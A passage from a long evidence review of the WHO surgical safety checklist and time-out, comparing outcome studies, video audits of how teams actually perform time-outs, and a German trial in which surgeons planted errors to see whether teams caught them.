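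| Essential scans on display | Surgeon and coordinator | The scan on the screen belongs to another patient |

The items on identity, antibiotics, sterility and scans check facts. In its guidelines, WHO (2009) suggests that the nurse confirm the identity, procedure and site by asking whether everyone agrees that this is patient X, having a named operation on a named side. The question contains the answer, so people can agree without checking anything. Elsewhere, WHO has the surgeon state these details for the nurse and anaesthetist to confirm, which has the same weakness. The check would be more independent if the nurse read from the consent form while the anaesthetist looked at the patient's wristband.

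The antibiotic item is the easiest to act on. If the patient has not had a dose, the anaesthetist gives one before the incision, and if the last dose was more than 60 minutes ago, the team considers another. The printed checklist has boxes for "yes" and "not applicable" but none for "no", so a completed form looks the same whether the patient already had the antibiotic or got it because the coordinator asked.

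The questions about critical steps, concerns and equipment problems are meant to start a discussion that brings out things only one person in the room may know. In the example, after hearing about the vein, the anaesthetist could ask for blood to be ready and the nurse could fetch the clamps. WHO allows a short version for familiar operations, in which the surgeon calls the case routine and says how long it will take, and the others reply that they have no special concerns. This is reasonable for a team's fourth hernia repair of the day, but a team that has not thought about the patient can say the same words.

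WHO includes introductions in the time-out because people who have spoken once are more likely to speak up later if they are worried, which matters most for junior staff. It is more lenient about missing scans than about other problems, and lets the surgeon decide whether to go ahead without an essential one.

### Marking the site

According to the chapter on wrong-site surgery in the WHO guidelines (2009), the surgeon who will operate should mark the skin at or beside the incision site. Only a colleague who will be present at the incision may do it instead. If possible, the patient should be awake and take part. The mark has to be in permanent ink so that it doesn't come off when the skin is cleaned, and nobody should mark a site that won't be operated on.

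WHO recommends marking the surgical site whenever the operation is on the left or right of a pair, or on one of several similar parts, such as fingers, ribs or vertebrae. Hospitals can use initials, a signature or an arrow, but should avoid a cross, because staff have taken it to mean "do not operate here".

The nurse and anaesthetist then compare the mark with the patient's records. WHO thinks neither the mark nor the records check would do much on its own to reduce wrong-site surgery. The surgeon may misread the records and mark the wrong side, or the team may read them correctly and still operate on the wrong leg.

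On the WHO checklist, the coordinator looks for the site mark at the sign-in, before the anaesthetic. The time-out item requires the team to agree on the site, but does not explicitly require anyone to look at the mark again. That first check would not have caught the mistake in the California case, because staff draped the wrong leg later. A hospital could catch this kind of mistake by having someone point to the mark during the time-out, once the drapes are on.

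Adopting a checklist can make surgical site marking more consistent. In *Effect of an Office-Based Surgical Safety System on Patient Outcomes*, which covers about 400 operations outside hospitals, the share of patients with a marked site rose from 69.9 to 97.8 percent.

### Four ways of comparing patients

Most studies of outcomes measure deaths and complications, such as infections, heavy bleeding and pneumonia. The four best known used different designs.

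*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison for 101 hospitals, using the health system's administrative records.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial in Norway. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in random order, so the specialties still waiting served as a comparison for those that had started.

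In *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2018), Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues recorded planned operations at 497 hospitals in 27 countries during one week and compared patients whose teams used the checklist with those whose teams did not.

| Study | Patients or operations | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 11.0% before, 7.0% after |
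| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | 109,341 before, 106,370 after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| Norway (Haugen and colleagues) | 2,212 without, 2,263 with | 1.6% without, 1.0% with (not significant) | 19.9% without, 11.5% with |
| 27 countries (Abbott and colleagues) | 4,538 without, 40,245 with | 1.0% without, 0.4% with | 16.9% without, 16.7% with (not significant) |

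"Not significant" means that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The death rates differ partly because the studies covered different operations. In Ontario, for example, three fifths of the operations were day cases and a fifth were on the eyes.

### What changed in the eight hospitals

The eight hospitals were in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. Each tried the checklist in one to four operating rooms. A full-time data collector followed patients until they went home, or for 30 days if they stayed longer.

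Wound infections fell from 6.2 to 3.4 percent, which could account for much of the fall in complications. Better use of antibiotics is a plausible reason, since the share of patients who received them at the right time, or rightly went without, rose from 56 to 83 percent. However, three hospitals also started giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common. Some of the benefit may therefore come from that change rather than from asking about antibiotics at the time-out.

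The change was greatest at one hospital in a poorer country, where correct use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 percent and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. Without this hospital, the overall complication rate still fell from about 10 to 7 percent.

The improvement at one hospital in a rich country is harder to explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics, a spoken check of the patient and site, and a sponge count. Staff there completed all six for 94 percent of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, so better compliance with the six steps cannot be the reason. The new team briefings may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal ones before. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study, which researchers call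 the Hawthorne effect.

The researchers checked for a Hawthorne effect by comparing operations with and without a data collector in the room, and found that the collector's presence did not explain the improvement. But the teams in the study rooms knew that their hospital was trying a new checklist, even when no data collector was there.

#### Are the effects too large to believe?

Critics doubt that a few questions could prevent nearly half of all deaths after surgery. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues argue that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of these deaths. They add that a reduction of nearly half is larger than the combined effect of the items on the checklist, many of which North American hospitals already required.

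This objection is stronger against the result for deaths than against the one for complications. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving antibiotics at the right time cut wound infections by 33 to 88 percent, so a large fall in infections is believable at hospitals that had often got the timing wrong. The result for deaths is also based on a small number of deaths, roughly 56 before and 32 after. A simple calculation that ignores differences between the hospitals gives a plausible range of 17 to 65 percent fewer deaths, so the true effect could be far smaller than the headline figure.

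Other small studies report even larger effects. In the office-based study, complications fell 82 percent, from 15.1 to 2.7 per 100 patients. Hospitals and clinics with disappointing results are probably less likely to publish them, so the average benefit may be smaller than the published results indicate.

Critics also point out that surgery has been getting safer for years, which can make any new practice look effective. This trend could seriously distort the results of a study lasting several years, but the eight-hospital study took less than a year. Haynes and colleagues also found no large improvement during 2007 among American hospitals in a national surgical quality programme.

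### What the Ontario figures rule out

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues compared operations at each hospital during two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after. They found no significant fall in deaths in any group of patients. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, but about five of the 101 hospitals would probably show a significant change by chance.

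In Ontario, after adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying were 9 percent lower with the checklist, with a plausible range from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher. The reduction was not statistically significant because this range includes no effect. The range rules out anything close to a halving of deaths, but not a useful benefit. If the checklist caused the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

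The ranges for Ontario and the eight hospitals overlap slightly, so a true reduction of just under a fifth would fit both, although it would be near the limit of each. The checklist may also work better in some places than in others, so the true reduction may differ between studies.

#### Was three months too short?

WHO objected that three months was too short a time to expect a benefit. Haynes and Atul Gawande made a similar point in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate in the medical journal BMJ. Gawande had led the WHO programme that developed the checklist.

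This objection is weak when defenders of the eight-hospital study make it. Its researchers began collecting results in the first week of checklist use and usually aimed to finish in less than three months. The Ontario hospitals had three months to get used to the checklist before the comparison period began. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

Haynes and Gawande also argued that Ontario's figures included many minor operations, in which few patients die anyway. But among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent. That relative drop of about 8 percent is close to the overall result and is also not statistically significant.

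#### Did the teams use it?

The better objection is that nobody knows how often Ontario's teams really went through the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92 percent of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98 percent after that. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, typically recorded whether the team had completed it, but nobody independently checked what the team had said or done.

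Haynes and Gawande describe something similar in England, where the health service required the checklist early on but gave hospitals little help. Hospitals documented the checklist at very high rates, but meaningful use was patchy. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use could explain their result. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort.

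If this explanation is right, the checklist may still deserve its reputation, but that doesn't help a government that wants to require it. Ontario's approach was in line with WHO's recommendations and similar to that of many other places, yet near-perfect reported use did not bring the large benefit many people expected.

Ontario's data on complications are also much less reliable than its records of deaths. The wound infection rate in Ontario's administrative records was about 0.6 percent, compared with 2 to 6 percent at the 2009 study's four hospitals in rich countries before they had the checklist. Ontario had more minor operations, but its records probably missed some infections too. Since infections accounted for much of the improvement in the 2009 study's eight hospitals, a similar improvement in Ontario could have gone unnoticed.

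Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. Accreditation already required site marking and identity checks, and oxygen monitoring had been standard for decades. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes* mentions good existing care and poor introduction of the checklist as reasons for the conflicting results.

### The randomised trials

Random assignment should settle part of this dispute, because better teams can't choose the checklist for themselves. In the Norwegian trial, complications fell by 8.4 percentage points, and patients went home 0.8 days earlier on average. The trial is the best evidence for the checklist, but the researchers left out many patients they should have counted.

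According to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, teams did not properly use the checklist in 25.6 percent of the operations where they were supposed to. The researchers excluded these operations and did not look into why this happened. If teams skipped the checklist mostly when a patient was in immediate danger, the remaining patients would have done better even if the checklist had no effect.

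This bias could account for much of the improvement, but probably not all of it. If the 2,263 operations in the analysis were the remaining 74.4 percent, the researchers excluded about 780. Those patients would have needed a complication rate of about 44 percent to bring the whole checklist group back to 19.9 percent, which seems unlikely. But if their rate was 30 percent, the true fall would have been from 19.9 to about 16 percent, less than half the reported improvement.

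The two groups also had different mixes of specialties, and patients in the checklist group were more likely to have emergency surgery, which should have made the checklist look worse. Two hospitals and five specialties are too few for random order to even out such differences reliably.

The same review describes a trial in India that assigned 700 patients to an operation with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound-related complications fell significantly, but the total complication rate did not. The staff knew which patients were in which group. If they treated patients in both groups, they may have carried habits from the checklist into operations without it, which would hide some of its benefit.

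### Whether fuller use brings better results

If Ontario's problem was poor use of the checklist, patients should do better where staff take it seriously. The most detailed test comes from South Carolina, where every hospital could join a voluntary programme. Fourteen hospitals, which together did nearly 40 percent of the state's inpatient surgery, completed all 12 steps. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* lists among the steps adapting the checklist to the hospital, testing it on a small scale, and watching and coaching the teams.

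*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the programme's 14 hospitals with the other 44 in the state. Mathias (2017) reports that the death rate fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013 at the 14 hospitals, and rose from 3.5 to 3.71 percent at the others. The rate at the 14 hospitals therefore fell by 16 percent. The 22 percent reduction that the programme's supporters usually quote is relative to the other hospitals.

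A hospital that finishes 12 voluntary steps probably has capable managers and cooperative surgeons, and might have improved anyway. HealthExec's *Surgical checklist improves mortality—if leadership, surgeons are engaged* quotes the researchers as saying that trends in deaths at the two groups of hospitals had not differed significantly before the programme. This makes a long-standing difference less likely, but the same managers could also have made other improvements at the same time.

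In the BMJ debate, Urbach and Dimick point out that deaths across South Carolina did not fall measurably. Haynes and Gawande do not dispute that teams able to improve are the most likely to use the checklist well, but reply that even motivated teams need tools. Both sides still want hospitals to keep the checklist, and Urbach and Dimick credit it with improving teamwork and involving nurses more.

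Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme with a lot of practical support. Haynes and Gawande report a 39 percent fall in deaths after inpatient surgery, while *Checking In on the Checklist* gives 36.6 percent. Patients who did not have operations saw no such fall, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals probably does not explain it. But the programme involved more than the checklist, and other changes in surgery could have contributed.

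#### Full and partial completion

WHO claims that deaths and complications fall more when teams complete the whole checklist. The best-known evidence comes from a Dutch hospital where teams did so for only 39 percent of operations, according to Urbach and colleagues. Compared with before the hospital adopted the checklist, the odds of death were 77 percent lower when teams completed all of it, 16 percent higher when they completed part of it, and 57 percent higher when they completed none of it. The 16 percent increase could be due to chance.

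The last figure shows that the comparison is flawed, because skipping a checklist can hardly be more dangerous than working in a hospital that has never had one. Teams probably tended to skip it for emergency patients, who were already more likely to die. The same selection makes the results for full completion look better than they are.

This criticism does not apply to every favourable study. Haynes and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients in the study rooms, including those whose teams skipped items.

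#### The comparison across 27 countries

Selection also affects the comparison of 27 countries, because a hospital that does not use the checklist probably differs in many other ways. After adjustment for age, illness and type of surgery, the odds of death were 51 percent lower for patients whose teams used the checklist. However, the rate of complications was almost the same.

A checklist that prevents infections and heavy bleeding should reduce complications as well as deaths. Hospitals that use it may have fewer deaths because they are better at treating complications once they occur, thanks to more staff or better intensive care. Abbott and colleagues accept that their result may reflect better care in general. The result is also based on only 44 deaths among patients without the checklist.

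### The state of the evidence in 2026

Abbott and colleagues also pooled their results with those of ten other studies, including Ontario's and the eight-hospital study. In the combined results, the odds of death were 25 percent lower and the odds of complications were 27 percent lower. Results differed between studies much more than chance would explain, so these averages are not a good forecast for any particular hospital.

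In the raw totals, complications seem more common with the checklist (7.4 percent) than without it (4.9 percent). This is because most of the patients without the checklist came from Ontario, where recorded complications were low, while many of those with it came from the 27-country study, where they were high. The pooled odds avoid this problem by comparing patients within each study before combining the results.

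González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed this meta-analysis and two others. All three found fewer complications and about a quarter fewer deaths. González Mariño rated confidence in each as critically low, the bottom grade of a standard tool for judging reviews. The grade concerns how the reviewers worked, including how they combined studies and checked for missing ones, and does not mean that the checklist fails. The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on overlapping and mostly observational studies.

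More recent work adds little to this evidence. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them randomised. *Prevalence of adverse events in hip and knee arthroplasties* (2025) reports fewer adverse events after the introduction of two checklists, but it is another before-and-after study.

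A large trial comparing surgery with and without the checklist is now unlikely because so many hospitals already use it. González Mariño advises against randomised studies for this reason. Researchers could still randomly assign hospitals to different ways of introducing or running the checklist, for example with and without coaching. This would test its defenders' main claim without taking the checklist away from anyone.

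For now, hospitals can reasonably expect a well-run checklist to prevent some complications, especially where teams often forget basic steps. It may also prevent some deaths, but a hospital that already performs these steps reliably should not expect to halve its death rate. There is much weaker evidence that simply requiring teams to complete the checklist is enough to help patients.

### The time-out alone, and wrong-site surgery

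All these figures are for the whole checklist and any training that came with it. None of the main studies measured the effect of the time-out separately. A patient may have done better because of the oxygen monitor at the sign-in, the antibiotic question at the time-out or the sponge count at the sign-out.

At three of the hospitals in the eight-hospital study, teams already confirmed the patient and site aloud in at least 98 percent of operations before the checklist was introduced. Complications still fell at all three, from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, from 7.5 to 5.5 percent and from 12.4 to 8.0 percent. The spoken identity check, the best-known part of the time-out, hardly changed at these hospitals, so it cannot explain the falls.

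The identity check is meant to prevent wrong-patient and wrong-site operations, so we wouldn't expect it to have much effect on infections or pneumonia. Neither the eight-hospital study nor the Ontario study listed such operations among its complications, so even a perfect identity check would have made almost no difference to their results.

WHO cites an estimate of one wrong-site or wrong-patient operation in every 50,000 to 100,000 procedures in the United States, which it equates to 1,500 to 2,500 a year. The rate and the yearly count are consistent only if the country carries out 125 to 150 million procedures a year. That is more than half of the 234 million operations that researchers estimated worldwide, so the yearly count of errors probably includes many from procedures outside operating rooms, or is too high.

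At the estimated rate, Ontario would have had one or two such cases in each three-month period, and the eight hospitals would most likely have had none. A study would need about 2.4 million operations in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from one in 50,000 to one in 100,000.

There is little direct evidence. Western Australia recorded ten wrong-site operations in 2004–2005 and four in 2005–2006. WHO mentions this as an encouraging sign, but with such small numbers the drop could easily be chance. A Kaiser Permanente organisation in California also reported fewer cases after introducing a checklist. WHO concluded in 2009 that there was still no good evidence that these checks reduce wrong-site surgery, although early results suggested that they did.

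Kwaan and colleagues' figure of 62 percent preventable cases also comes from very few patients. According to WHO, they analysed 13 wrong-site operations, so 62 percent is probably eight of them.

Wrong-site operations are so rare that a hospital can't use them to judge whether its time-outs work. A hospital with 20,000 operations a year would expect one every two and a half to five years, and could go a decade without any even if its teams never checked. It would learn more from watching how teams do the time-out, or from planting an error to see whether they notice.

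## What happens during real time-outs

Researchers can check how well teams use the WHO checklist by watching them in the operating room, as they did at 294 British operations for *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013). But observation is time-consuming, and staff may be more careful while they are being watched.

Some hospitals now use operating-room recorders instead, which run continuously and collect video, sound, the patient's vital signs and data from surgical equipment. Researchers can replay a time-out as often as they like, count how many people were listening and compare what the team said with what a nurse ticked in the patient's record.

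*Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency* (Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 clinical studies of operating-room recorders. All 17 used the OR Black Box, and its founder co-authored 13 of them. The company has a commercial interest in findings that cast doubt on hospitals' existing records, so it helps to look at how the researchers scored what they saw.

Observers usually give each time-out three scores. Compliance is whether the team held it at the right time. Engagement is the share of people in the room who stopped other work and paid attention. Quality, which corresponds to fidelity, is the share of checklist items that the team went through. Suppose a team of six holds its time-out at the right time, before the incision. Five people pay attention while one is still opening instruments, and the surgeon covers four of the eight items. The team would score 100 percent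 for compliance, 83 percent for engagement and 50 percent for quality. None of these scores measures whether anyone would have noticed a mistake.

### Forty-five operations in Copenhagen

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video from one gynaecological operating room at Rigshospitalet, a large Copenhagen hospital, with patient records. The recorder captured 47 operations between August and October 2021. The researchers excluded two because the sound failed in one and the patient withdrew consent in the other.

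The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, eight of them in the time-out. Staff can see it only on a computer screen, where the circulating nurse ticks the items. The surgeon did the talking in 43 of the 45 time-outs, so the person going through the checklist was rarely the one filling it in.

All 45 teams held a time-out. They covered an average of 47 percent of its items aloud, but the nurses ticked 95 percent.

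| Time-out item | Operations where someone said it | Operations where the nurse ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 45 | 45 |
| Procedure | 45 | 45 |
| Surgical site | 34 | 45 |
| Problems the surgeon expects | 31 | 41 |
| Problems the anaesthetist expects | 10 | 40 |
| Introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Patient's position | 0 | 43 |
| Sterile field | 0 | 40 |

The nurses ticked 342 items, but the teams covered only 168, so at least 174 ticks, just over half, were for items nobody mentioned during the time-out.

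The teams reliably confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure. Most of what they left out was discussion. In 35 operations, nobody mentioned whether the anaesthetist had any concerns. In 11 operations, nobody stated the surgical site, though this matters less for surgery on the uterus than for surgery on an ovary, because a patient has two ovaries.

The median time-out took 42 seconds, and the shortest took about 12. On average, 77 percent of the people present were paying attention. The researchers did not count people as paying attention if they were putting on gloves, opening instruments, using a phone or chatting.

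#### How much the scoring rule matters

Møller and colleagues counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time. This can make a team look more careless than it was. Staff checked the anaesthetic machine and the oxygen monitor before operations but rarely said so, so these checks were scored as missing from the sign-in. Teams counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out.

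In the time-out, the rule most affects the last two items in the table. Teams that discussed the patient's position generally did so before the anaesthetic, and a nurse can check silently that the instruments are sterile. If these two items are left out, the teams covered 62 percent of the time-out and the nurses ticked 96 percent. The gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 34, which is still large. The rule is reasonable for the remaining items because, for example, an anaesthetist who is worried about heavy bleeding needs to tell the surgeon.

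The nurses' records were wrong in both directions. All 45 teams confirmed the patient's identity at the sign-in, but the nurses ticked this item in only 39 cases. The nurses recorded 42 sign-outs, but the video shows only 36, so at least six records describe a sign-out that happened at the wrong time or not at all.

The study is small. It covers a single operating room between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., and almost all the operations were planned. The raters settled most scores by discussion, and one of them rated the last ten operations alone. They watched the videos at the recorder company in Toronto, whose founder, Teodor Grantcharov, co-wrote the paper. That commercial interest is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the study, but it is hard to see how it could have led the raters to miss 40 rounds of introductions.

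### Similar results in Belgium

A Belgian study of 212 procedures on blood vessels found almost the same gap. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) explain that two raters scored the videos separately and that their scores agreed well, which is an improvement on the Copenhagen method. The recorder's maker, Surgical Safety Technologies, gives the main figures in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (2026). Teams began a time-out in 87.7 percent of procedures. Staff reported completing 95.5 percent of the items on average, but the raters observed 46.8 percent. The patient's name was the only item without a clear difference between reported and observed completion.

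The close match with Copenhagen is partly luck, since the two hospitals used different checklists. But they are in different countries and do different kinds of surgery, and both recorded about twice as much as their teams said.

Neither study establishes why staff tick items that nobody has mentioned, but they may be filling in the record later. *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* reports errors in 1.3 percent of entries when operating-room staff documented an event as it happened, 27 percent when they were up to ten minutes late and 38 percent when they were more than 20 minutes late. For the time-out itself, the study links only the longest delays to errors, and the estimate is imprecise. The odds of an error could be anywhere from 9 to 14,000 times as high.

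Turley and Brindle suggest another reason. The person who reports on the checklist is on the team doing it, and may be under pressure to report good results. A manager may question a blank box but probably won't notice a false tick. The operator at Deer Park described a similar habit with the box for conflicting work.

### Thousands of recorded operations

Larger studies confirm that teams almost always hold a time-out. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,243 operations at seven North American academic centres. *The Operating Room Black Box* (Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,879 planned operations at one American hospital.

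| Study | Operations | Time-out held | Engagement | Items covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | 45 | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Riley and colleagues | 7,243 | 98.4% | 75.5% | About 24% |
| Al Abbas and colleagues (2022) | 3,879 | 100% | 98% | 61% |

The 24 percent figure is a weighted average calculated from two rates that Riley and colleagues report. Teams covered 31.3 percent of the prompts in the 42.6 percent of operations where they introduced themselves, and 18.7 percent in the rest.

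A hospital should not use the last column as a ranking, because the researchers do not seem to have scored items in the same way. The two American samples probably overlap, since they cover nearly the same months and share several authors. If all 3,879 operations were also in the larger study, they would make up 54 percent of it. Their 61 percent average would then bring the larger study's average to at least 33 percent, even if the other centres had covered nothing. The larger study's actual average was about 24 percent, so either the overlap is small or the researchers scored items differently.

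Engagement is also hard to compare. Riley and colleagues gave time-outs a separate engagement score of around 0.9, while the 75.5 percent in the table is the share of staff who paused and took part. The 98 percent at the single hospital may therefore reflect a looser definition of engagement as well as more attentive staff.

Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, went on to compare checklist scores with outcomes for 4,581 patients, using software to review the video. Higher scores were associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 0.97). If this ratio applies to each point on a 100-point scale, patients whose team scored 20 points higher would have 46 percent lower odds of dying. That seems a large effect for a conversation of about a minute, and the result has the same weakness as the earlier comparisons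 of full and partial checklists.

### What teams notice when the surgeon is wrong

Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues (2020), in *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*, tested whether time-outs catch errors. Over 16 months, two senior surgeons at a German children's surgery department gave false information in 120 of 1,800 time-outs, following a random list. Parents had consented, but the other people in the room did not know about the study. The researchers kept errors to fewer than one in ten operations so that staff would not start to expect them.

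In this department the surgeon begins the time-out by using the consent form to confirm the child's name, date of birth and procedure, then mentions allergies and other risks. The anaesthetist and nurse follow. For the trial, the list set the kind of error, and the surgeon chose a believable example. He might give another common name, say right instead of left, or announce a different operation on the same part of the body. He might also invent an allergy or leave out a real one, call a girl a boy, or give an age up to 50 percent too high or too low.

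An error counted as caught if anyone objected aloud by the end of the surgeon's part. If nobody did, the surgeon corrected it himself, as the ethics board required. In the researchers' example, he says the patient has no allergies and later "remembers" that the mother mentioned an allergy to the antibiotic amoxicillin.

The researchers expected teams to catch about 95 percent of the errors. They caught 65 of 120, or 54 percent.

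| False information | Times planted | Times caught | Share caught | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 30 | 23 | 77% | 58–90% |
| Name | 15 | 10 | 67% | 38–88% |
| Site or side | 15 | 9 | 60% | 32–84% |
| Allergy | 14 | 7 | 50% | 23–77% |
| Procedure | 16 | 7 | 44% | 20–70% |
| Age | 30 | 9 | 30% | 15–49% |

The ranges are wide because there were few errors of each kind. Teams were clearly better at noticing the wrong sex than the wrong age, but the order of the four kinds in between could easily be due to chance. The result for age is a little unfair to the teams, because calling a ten-year-old eleven would have counted as an error.

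The surgeons gave a false name, procedure or site 46 times, and nobody objected in 20 of those cases (43 percent). Teams were no better at catching dangerous errors than less serious ones. They caught 33 of the 60 errors in name, site, procedure or allergy (55 percent) and 32 of the 60 in sex or age (53 percent).

The teams completed every element of the time-out in all 120 operations, so a rater watching on video would have given them full marks on the usual measures, compliance and quality. Those scores can show when nobody could have caught an error because nobody mentioned the item, but not whether a team is checking the surgeon's words or just waiting for him to finish.

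#### Hearing an error and objecting to it

The 54 percent depends on both noticing the error and speaking up. If staff objected to 90 percent of the errors they noticed, for example, they must have noticed 60 percent of all the errors. The researchers did not ask staff afterwards why they had kept quiet, so it is unknown how many errors went unnoticed and how many were noticed but not mentioned.

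The test was easy in some ways, because the correct information was in the room, on the consent form and in the anaesthetist's notes. In the thyroid case, by contrast, the documents contained the laboratory's mistake.

In other ways it was harder than a real mix-up. The surgeon knew the correct side and would have operated on it, so a nurse who heard "right" instead of "left" might have taken it for a slip of the tongue, but would probably object if he reached for the wrong leg. The anaesthetist also had to state the child's allergies later in the time-out and might have corrected the surgeon then. The trial therefore doesn't show that teams would let 46 percent of wrong-side operations go ahead, but it does show that agreement with a surgeon's statement is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

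The trial covered only planned operations in one department. Another hospital could do better or worse, but it has little reason to assume 95 percent without testing. The German researchers based their assumption of 95 percent on experience in their own department.

### What makes a time-out better or worse

#### The surgeon's part

Surgeons have a lot of influence on how a time-out goes, but in the Belgian study, experienced surgeons were less likely to start one and less likely to complete it thoroughly. PSNet's *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist* summarises a study in which trained observers found that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3 percent of operations. Teams completed more of it when the surgeon supported it and when leadership and communication were good. The observers rated both teamwork and completion, so a good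 impression of a team may have raised both scores.

For *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 328 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses at four hospitals in Zhongshan, China. The average score for carrying out the time-out was 3.48 when someone senior started it and 2.74 when someone junior did. But staff with senior titles reported lower scores than junior staff, and surgeons reported lower scores than nurses. Senior surgeons may therefore be the best people to start the time-out, but also the most inclined to skip it.

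The survey is weaker evidence than the video studies because staff described their own behaviour and the published averages are inconsistent. Combining the scores for day and night staff gives an overall average of 3.07, and combining those for trained and untrained staff gives 2.81, but the paper reports 2.95. The general pattern may still be right despite these discrepancies.

#### Stopping other work

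Only 31 percent of the Chinese staff said that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses all stopped work for the time-out. Riley and colleagues report that in North America about a quarter of the staff in the room carried on with something else. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* reports that at one hospital at least one person was actively distracted in only 10.2 percent of time-outs. That study probably used a narrower definition, since someone can keep arranging instruments without seeming distracted.

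Most time-outs at that hospital ran without interruption, and the most common reason for an interruption was to verify information about the patient. Staff stopped ten time-outs because of a safety concern. A manager who wants smooth time-outs should be careful not to discourage people from interrupting to check something.

Introductions may help people stop and listen. In Riley and colleagues' study, 80 percent of staff paused when the team introduced itself, compared with 72 percent when it did not. Teams that did introductions also covered more of the other items, although some of the difference may come from counting introductions as an item. Conscientious teams could also be more likely both to introduce themselves and to cover the other items. A hospital would have to assign introductions at random to find out whether they improve the rest of the time-out.

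#### Hierarchy

In the German trial, anaesthetists made 64 percent of the catches, nurses 28 percent, junior surgeons 6 percent and medical students 1 percent. Muensterer and colleagues think hierarchy may be part of the reason, because a trainee who corrects a senior surgeon takes more of a risk. They suggest this could also explain why teams did well at catching errors about the child's sex, which are obvious and fairly harmless to point out.

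The anaesthetists' knowledge could explain their success at least as well. They need the child's age, weight and allergies for their own work, they have to speak during the time-out, and they don't report to the surgeon. A student may never have seen the consent form. Either explanation is another reason to have someone other than the surgeon read from the form.

#### Night shifts

Night staff in the Chinese survey gave the time-out an average score of 2.79, compared with 3.21 for day staff. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fewer people on duty and sicker patients who cannot wait. The explanation is plausible, but the video studies provide little evidence about nights. The Copenhagen recorder was off at night, and the Belgian study and the 2022 American study covered planned operations, which mostly happen during the day. Hospitals that judge their time-outs from such recordings are probably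 looking at their better ones.

#### Length

A team cannot say much in 12 seconds, so a very short time-out is a fairly reliable sign that the team has left things out. Otherwise, length is a poor guide to how much the team covered. Among the cardiac teams that Zagarese and colleagues observed, those that rated the time-out as more useful spent longer on it. The correlation was 0.62, but it fell to 0.35 after the researchers adjusted for surgeon and hospital, so much of the difference in length came from those two factors. The researchers measured the length themselves and took the ratings from a survey.

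In Copenhagen, teams covered more of the whole checklist before longer operations, by about 3 percentage points for each extra hour between the incision and closing the wound. They may have taken more care because long operations are usually more complicated.

#### Repetition

Staff hear the same questions several times a day, and almost all the answers are correct. WHO estimates that one operation in 50,000 is done on the wrong site or the wrong patient. At that rate, a nurse who attends 500 operations a year would see one every 100 years on average. Muensterer and colleagues worry that the time-out becomes a recitation that people sit through passively.

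There is little evidence that adding more checks makes this worse. *No signs of check-list fatigue* describes three hospitals that introduced an extra briefing during the operation. After the change, the share of mandatory items that teams covered in the time-out before the operation rose from 94 to 97 percent. That share had little room to rise, so the useful finding is that it did not fall. But the study compared periods before and after the change, and it measured only whether teams covered the items, which people can do from habit without thinking about the answers.

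#### The checklist itself

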